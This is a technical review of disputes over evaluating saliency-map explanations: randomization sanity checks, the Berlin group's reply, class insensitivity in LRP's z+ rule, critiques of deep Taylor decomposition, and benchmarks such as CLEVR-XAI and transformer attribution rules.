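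Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only the digit, so the correct map for a trained network may well resemble the map for a random one. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one, so it passed the test.

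This shows that the result depends on the task, but it doesn't answer the original criticism of Guided Backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld compared separately trained networks with fully random ones. The two kinds of network differ in their lower layers as well as their upper ones, so a method that ignores the upper layers could still pass the comparison.

### The reply from Berlin

Binder, Weber and colleagues, including Lapuschkin, Montavon, Müller and Samek, gave the group's own reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. They start from a conflict between two tests. The gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients do better than Guided Backpropagation and LRP under randomization, but worse in a version of the patch perturbation test. For the perturbation test, they replaced the 30 most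 relevant regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. They then give several reasons why the randomization test might be the one at fault.

**Noise gets the best score.** SSIM multiplies a term for the average brightness of two windows A and B by the term

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the windows, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If the covariance can't be negative, the term is smallest when it is zero, as it is for unrelated noise. With variances of 0.05 and the usual C₂ of 0.0009, it is then about 0.009. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps. Since gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise,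 the test can't separate the effect of the random weights from the noisiness of the method.

The argument is a sound objection to ranking methods by SSIM, but it doesn't show that the gradient passes the randomization test for the wrong reason. Although a gradient map looks noisy, it is always the same for a given network and image, so it changes in the test only because the weights have changed.

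Suppose a network's lower layers compute φ(x) and its upper layers compute g, so that the output is g(φ(x)). If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, randomizing g can't make the output respond to it, so a faithful map must give the pixel a score of zero before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues illustrate this with VGG-16, keeping the lower layers and randomizing everything above layer 12. In the LRP maps, a lake surface and a lawn stayed irrelevant for all five sets of random weights.

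The argument strictly holds only for pixels that φ ignores completely, and few lake pixels probably meet that condition. Binder and colleagues again used LRP, the method under dispute, to show that φ itself neglects the lake. They could have checked this independently by changing the lake pixels and measuring how much φ(x) changed.

**Randomizing one layer barely changes the output of some networks.** ResNets contain skip connections, which copy activations past a layer and add them back in afterwards, so the copied part stays the same if that layer becomes random. In a ResNet-34 with one random layer, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. The part of the LRP map that ran through the skip connection was practically identical, and the whole map hardly changed, as a faithful explanation should when the output is nearly the same.

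This is a good argument against randomizing one layer at a time in a ResNet. It doesn't carry over to the main experiment of Adebayo and colleagues, because Inception v3 has no such skip connections and the top-down version begins with the output layer, which no connection bypasses.

**Large activations go on dominating.** The last argument applies to any ReLU network. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups of activations, and every activation in the large group is at least K times as big as any in the small group. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Binder and colleagues bound the probability that the small group contributes more to the neuron than the large group. With groups of equal size, the bound is

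1/2 − arctan(K) / π

This gives 3.2% for K = 10 and 15% for K = 2. If the small group has nine times as many members, it gives 9% for K = 10. Regions with strong activations will therefore usually contribute most to the output even when the layer above is random, and maps that follow these contributions will highlight the same regions as before.

The proof shows that the probability is conditional on the large group's contributions adding up to a positive number, which happens half the time. The theorem as stated describes the joint event that the large group's sum is positive and the small group's sum exceeds it, which is half as likely, at most 1.6% for K = 10. This slip makes the theorem weaker than it could be, but the condition also points to a limit. With random weights, the large group is as likely to count against the output as for it. The theorem thus explains why the same regions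 stay bright in an unsigned map, but a signed map should still change a great deal. Binder and colleagues themselves recommend signed scores, as do Sundararajan and Taly. The theorem also covers only a single neuron, and Binder and colleagues rely on examples to extend it to a whole network.

### What the reply concedes and what it rests on

Binder and colleagues do not dispute that an explanation should change when the weights do. They accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization changes the map at all, but object to using the similarity score to rank methods that pass. Their position is closer to that of the original paper than the tone of their reply suggests. Adebayo and colleagues wrote about ruling methods out for certain tasks, and hoped their work would be a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

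The case against ranking begins with the conflict between the two tests, and the reply uses the perturbation test as its standard. Samek, Binder and others in the group had introduced that test themselves, and LRP had done well on it from the start. Binder and colleagues admit that it is imperfect, because a photograph with blurred patches is unlike a natural image and a different kind of blurring would give different numbers. But they say it at least examines a network someone might use, whereas nobody deploys a network with random layers. That is true, but the random network doesn't have to be useful in itself, because it serves as a control, like the placebo in a drug trial.

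A more serious problem is that Guided Backpropagation also beats the gradient on the perturbation test, although its maps barely depend on the upper layers, where the network distinguishes between classes. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and blurring its edges will lower the score of the predicted class whether or not the map has anything to do with that class. A method that marks conspicuous edges can therefore do well on the test. On this reading, the two tests conflict because the perturbation test misses a fault that randomization detects. The reply offers no experiment to decide between the two readings. One could start by running the perturbation test on photographs with two labelled objects and explaining each label in turn.

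### The repaired tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test by proposing two new versions of it. Weber and Lapuschkin had co-written the 2022 reply, and Anna Hedström worked at TU Berlin and Fraunhofer HHI.

To reduce the effect of noise, the smooth version adds slight noise to the input 50 times and averages the resulting maps before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. It also randomizes from the bottom layer up, so that no trained lower layers can preserve the old pattern. As the reply had predicted, the gradient and SmoothGrad lost the most from this averaging, while Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z+ rule were barely affected. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If noise were the main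 reason for the differences, removing it should have closed much more than a tenth of the gap.

The efficient version drops the comparison of maps. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is high if the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase in entropy after all layers have become random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

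Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to give a less orderly map for a random network. They tested ten methods on four combinations of network and data, and no method ranked best on all four. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. Random scores, included as a control, ranked lower than under the original test, as they should. However, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below them by small margins.

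A histogram doesn't record where in the image the scores are. If randomization shuffled the pixels of a map, the two maps would look nothing alike, but their entropy would be the same and the method would score zero. Both repairs also drop the part of the original test that Guided Backpropagation failed. Its maps stayed the same when only the upper layers were randomized. Once the bottom layer is randomized too, every activation above it changes, and nearly every map changes as well.

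To find out which version is most reliable, Hedström and colleagues checked whether each version's results stay stable under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. They combined the two checks into a score from 0 to 1 for 16 combinations of task and methods.

| Version of the test | Average reliability | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0 of 16 |
| Smooth | 0.62 | 7 of 16 |
| Efficient | 0.65 | 9 of 16 |

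One of the repaired tests always scored highest, but often by less than the variation between runs. No version scored above 0.74 in any setting. All ten methods changed to some degree when the weights did, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all of them pass the yes-or-no check. If the test is useful only as a yes-or-no check, as the reply maintains, it no longer excludes any of the methods that started the dispute.

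### When the criteria disagree

Researchers still use randomization, though with less confidence in any single number. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which introduces a variant of LRP, cites the Berlin reply and treats the test only as a complementary diagnostic. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents an image classifier that produces its own attribution map, shows how much the result depends on the measure of similarity. After full randomization, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But the top 10% of patches in each map overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

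*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar split for LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches of similar colour instead of single pixels. On two randomized networks, the shapes in their maps still correlated at about 0.86, although the pixel ranking had changed. Both methods divide the input image into patches before running the network, so the outlines are the same for any weights.

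Perturbation tests have the same weakness. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, their results depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the experimenter tracks the predicted class or the true one.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are to be expected because the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims. They prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a model computes max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5 · x₃ and all three inputs equal 1, so it outputs 1.5. One explanation consists of x₁ and another consists of x₃.

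- If we keep only the named input and set the others to zero, x₁ preserves an output of 1 and x₃ only 0.5, so x₁ is the better explanation.
- If we remove only the named input, the output stays at 1.5 without x₁, because x₂ takes its place, but falls to 1 without x₃. Now x₃ is better.

Both calculations are correct. Keeping an input tests whether it is enough to support the prediction, and removing it tests whether the prediction depends on it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people should choose a criterion based on how they will use the explanation. They give the example of US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision.

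Their framework covers tests that change the input of a fixed model, which includes patch perturbation but not randomized weights. Their reasoning still applies to the dispute with the Berlin group. Perturbation results matter to a developer who wants to know which regions of a photograph support a prediction. But a developer who wants to know why the network chose one class over another needs a map that depends on the upper layers, and a good perturbation score doesn't guarantee that.

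## Rules that ignore the upper layers: the Sixt papers and the revision of LRP

The z+ rule, which DTD uses for every layer except the first, gives nearly the same map whichever class the user wants to explain. By 2019, several researchers had noticed this class insensitivity and proposed remedies. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) explained the insensitivity mathematically. As relevance passes down through a deep network, it loses the direction it had in the upper layers, so these layers can change the map's strength but hardly its pattern. In the paper's example, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. The L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371 after both maps were scaled to the range 0 to 1.

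### Why relevance loses its direction

A layer passes relevance down by multiplying a vector of relevances by a matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to input i. Under the z+ rule no share is negative, and each column sums to 1. Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the matrix

[[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]

and that one class starts with the relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). These vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0.

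| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

Each layer keeps the sum of the two entries at 1 but shrinks their difference to a fifth of its previous value. After a few layers the product of the matrices is close to rank one, so its columns are all nearly multiples of a single vector c. The result is then approximately a multiple of c for any relevance passed down from the upper layers. Those layers determine only the multiple's size and sign, and rescaling the heatmap for display removes the size.

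Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if the corresponding neurons share no inputs, so convergence depends on how thoroughly the layers mix their inputs. Dense layers meet the condition, but convolutions mix only neighbouring positions, so convergence across the whole image is slower.

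Real networks have a limited number of layers, and the theorem doesn't establish how close to rank one their matrix products get. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. With non-negative entries, the columns agreed to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

Negative shares can prevent convergence. For example, LRP-0 could produce the matrix [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]]. Its columns still sum to 1, but it doubles the difference between the two entries of a relevance vector at each layer. The cosine similarity between the two classes' relevance vectors falls to −0.6 after one layer and −0.88 after two.

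### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested these two ImageNet classifiers on 200 validation images in three ways:

- They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using SSIM.
- They randomized the weights from the top layer down, as Adebayo and colleagues had done. Randomizing the last layer sometimes only reversed the sign of a map, so they also compared the inverted map and kept the higher SSIM.
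- They left the network unchanged, started the backward pass from random relevance vectors, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors at each layer.

In the comparison of classes, one group of methods had an SSIM very close to 1, and the others had values between 0.4 and 0.8. The weight test split the methods into the same groups. In the third test, every modified backpropagation method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The methods that failed included the z+ rule, LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. With α = 5 and β = 4, LRP-αβ converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy.

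The first and third tests don't alter the network, so the objections that Binder and colleagues later raised against randomized weights don't apply to them. The cosine measure, however, can't detect whether relevance moves from one part of the image to another, because Sixt and colleagues computed it separately at each position in convolutional layers. The comparison of classes uses whole maps, so it can detect such shifts.

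DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, passes back differences from a reference input. It keeps positive and negative contributions separate but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this influence, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted, which is good evidence that negative values matter.

The proof does not cover PatternAttribution, whose matrices can contain negative entries. Sixt and colleagues found that it converged more slowly than the z+ rule, but they tested only one set of patterns. They also accept that class insensitivity may do little harm in some applications, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, where local, low-level features are enough and there is no competing object.

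### Revisions before the criticism

The Berlin group had already begun to revise its choice of rules. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommended LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 for CaffeNet, but the z+ rule for the deeper GoogleNet, where that rule was more stable. The tutorial also advised using few dense layers, so that relevance would stay connected to the predicted concept.

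By 2019 many users had moved to composite rules. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested whether these were better. They used LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. Some versions also had a flat rule at the pixels, dividing a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs.

They measured the share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box and multiplied it by the ratio of image area to box area. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1. They used photographs from Pascal VOC, where one image can contain several labelled classes, and ImageNet, where each image has one label.

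| Rules | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with α = 2 and flat rule | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite with α = 1 and flat rule | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 in all layers | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2 in all layers | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| z+ rule in all layers | 1.49 | 1.61 |

The composite rules gained most on Pascal VOC, where a map has to distinguish between several objects. On ImageNet, the composite with α = 1 did no better than LRP-αβ with α = 2 in all layers. The test assumes that the networks rely mainly on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings, and covering the object lowered the class score more.

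Their paper appeared in October 2019 and states that LRP-αβ distinguishes poorly between classes. The 2020 criticism therefore explained a fault that the group had already acknowledged. But the group did not abandon the z+ rule. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) still lists it as an alternative default for image networks, because it has no parameters to set and gives only positive scores.

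Montavon and colleagues introduced LRP-γ in a book chapter, also in 2019. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applies it to the middle layers as part of a composite rule. According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), a larger γ in the lower layers makes explanations more robust and brings them closer to Shapley values. But a larger γ also brings LRP-γ closer to the z+ rule, which weakens the negative shares that prevent convergence. In Sixt and colleagues' simulations, matrices with a small negative part still converged, so a large γ may make the map less sensitive to the upper layers.

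Other researchers tried contrastive variants. Gu and colleagues (2018) subtracted a map for all other classes from the map for the target class. Zhang and colleagues (2018) had independently arrived at the z+ rule, which they called Excitation Backpropagation. Their contrastive version changes only the final dense layer, where it subtracts the shares computed from the negated weights. Both groups reported better class sensitivity.

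### What the revisions can change

Sixt and colleagues reply that none of these revisions removes the convergence. With a composite rule on VGG-16, relevance keeps its direction through the dense layers and begins to converge in the convolutional ones. Randomizing the upper layers does change the map, but mainly by making coarse regions brighter or darker. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the dense layers can adjust the brightness of 64 regions, but not the pattern within each one.

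The composite rule helps less on ResNet-50. The network averages over all positions before its only dense layer, so each position in the last convolutional layer starts with the same gradient. The convolutions below work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, which is small enough for a few convolutional layers to mix all of them.

This answer is compatible with the gains that Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured. A map can shift relevance from a cat to a dog elsewhere in the photograph just by brightening one region and darkening another, which improves its score on the bounding-box test. But the test doesn't measure whether the map shows which details of the dog the network used. On VGG-16, composite rules therefore reduce class insensitivity at the scale of whole objects, while finer details can remain insensitive to the upper layers.

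The contrastive variants also recover some information. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the second class's map from the first after three layers gives (0.008, −0.008). The signs are correct, but the difference is less than 1% of its original size. In a network with stronger convergence, rounding errors could hide it. Sixt and colleagues add that the variant by Zhang and colleagues would become insensitive again if the network had additional dense layers.

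### The case against deep Taylor decomposition

DTD was supposed to justify the z+ rule, so the rule's failure also raised doubts about the theory. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined the theory in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions where its gradient is constant. A first-order Taylor expansion is reliable only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding the network layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which the root point may lie.

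If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, they show that DTD reduces to

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where x̃ is the root point and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Apart from the constant term, this is the gradient times the distance from the root point. If the root point is the origin and has no relevance, the result is gradient × input. Montavon and colleagues had wanted to avoid the instability of the gradient, but with fixed root points DTD brings it back.

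If the root points move with the input, DTD's scores depend on how they move. Suppose a neuron's activation a is also the network's output, and a = 1. With a root point r, the neuron's relevance is a − r, and DTD differentiates this expression to explain the layer below. A fixed root point, r = 0.5, and a moving one, r = 2a − 1.5, are both 0.5 at a = 1, so both give the neuron a relevance of 0.5. But the relevance is a − 0.5 with the fixed root point and 1.5 − a with the moving one. The slopes are 1 and −1, so the moving root point reverses the signs of the scores in the layer below. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that DTD could justify any explanation.

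That conclusion applies to their general definition of DTD, which allows almost any root point in the right region. Montavon and colleagues also recommend choosing a point that has zero relevance and that the layer could receive as input. The standard rules treat the factor multiplying the activation as constant, so they never differentiate a moving root point. So although the proof shows that a user cannot determine which rule is right from DTD alone, it doesn't show that LRP maps are arbitrary.

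A constant factor is plausible only if the root points stay in the input's region, and the standard rules don't ensure this. Sixt and Landgraf tested it on a three-layer network with ten neurons per layer, random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 inputs and checked whether each root point had the same gradient as its input. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points did. At 13.85% of them, the network's output was exactly the same as at the input, so moving to the root point could not explain that output. LRP-0, the w² rule and the z+ rule also fell short of 100% on the gradient test.

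Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for a root point to be valid, so the true share of valid root points may be even lower. One small random network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how large the errors are in a trained classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks, where the number of regions can grow exponentially.

### The CLEVR-XAI benchmark and its re-run

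In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek of Fraunhofer HHI disputed the practical importance of the convergence. Each of the benchmark's 39,761 simple questions is about a property of one object in a synthetic scene, such as its colour, and they measured how much of the relevance fell on that object. LRP scored 0.85, Integrated Gradients 0.71, Guided Backpropagation 0.58 and the gradient 0.49.

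The best version of LRP used the z+ rule in all hidden layers and the zB rule at the pixels, the configuration that Montavon and colleagues had derived from DTD. Composite rules did equally well or worse, and LRP-ε in all layers did very poorly. Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the same simple questions, which favours methods with many settings. But LRP also scored highest when they applied the same settings to complex questions. On the strictest measure for those questions, LRP scored 0.82 and Integrated Gradients 0.67.

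Arras and colleagues suggest that convergence may become a problem only in very deep networks, since it did not seem to harm the maps of their 12-layer network. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier measurements of Sixt and colleagues, who found a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 for the z+ rule on a network with only six layers.

Arras and colleagues also question whether maps need to be class-sensitive. They find it unsurprising that the maps for different classes look similar, because an image classifier detects the features of all classes and combines them only in its last layer. But the last layer weights those features differently for each class, and a faithful map should reflect those weights.

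Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network, reached a similar accuracy of 93.47%, and compared 1,000 maps from the z+ rule. The map highlighted a different object when they changed the question, but it looked the same when they kept the question and explained a wrong answer, such as "sphere" instead of "cube".

They attribute this to the design of the network, which pairs the 64 positions in its last convolutional layer and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair. The question affects the activations before they enter the dense layers, so the z+ rule can find the right object from these activations even if it ignores the layers near the output. A high score on the benchmark therefore doesn't rule out the fault that Sixt and colleagues described.

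The re-run doesn't prove that the maps highlight the wrong pixels, because a network has to look at the same object whether it decides for a cube or a sphere. But an edge that counts for a cube should count against a sphere, and the z+ rule cannot show this because it gives no negative scores. Sixt and Landgraf also warn that if a developer retrained only the final layers for a new task, the map would not show the change.

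### How researchers choose rules now

LRP also needs new rules for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their attention layers combine information from different parts of the input, using weights that depend on the input. In 2022, Ali and colleagues, including Montavon and Müller, proposed the AH rule, which treats these weights as constants. AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Lapuschkin, Samek and others published in 2024, also passes relevance through the calculation of the weights.

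Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, chose between these rules by measuring faithfulness. Farnoush Rezaei Jafari works at TU Berlin and BIFOLD, and the other researchers are at Microsoft. Their models identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. They ran a perturbation test twice, starting with the most relevant input features in the first run and the least relevant in the second, and removing features in order. They measured faithfulness as the area under the class-score curve of the second run minus that of the first, so higher is better.

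| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT Blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with AH rule | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| AttnLRP | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| Gradient × input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the AH rule for the Gemma model and AttnLRP for the others. Gradient × input did worse than random scores on two of the three models, which supports the group's decision to depart from the gradient. But like the patch perturbation test, the measure tracks only the predicted class, so it can't detect class insensitivity.

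Another of their experiments gives more evidence about the upper layers. They trained a model to predict how cells respond when a gene is altered, using simulated data in which they knew which genes regulate which. As controls, they used fully random models and models with trained lower layers but an untrained upper part. After five epochs of training, LRP scores identified more of the true regulatory links than in either control. They trained only the upper part during those epochs, so the improvement over the partly trained control must come from there.
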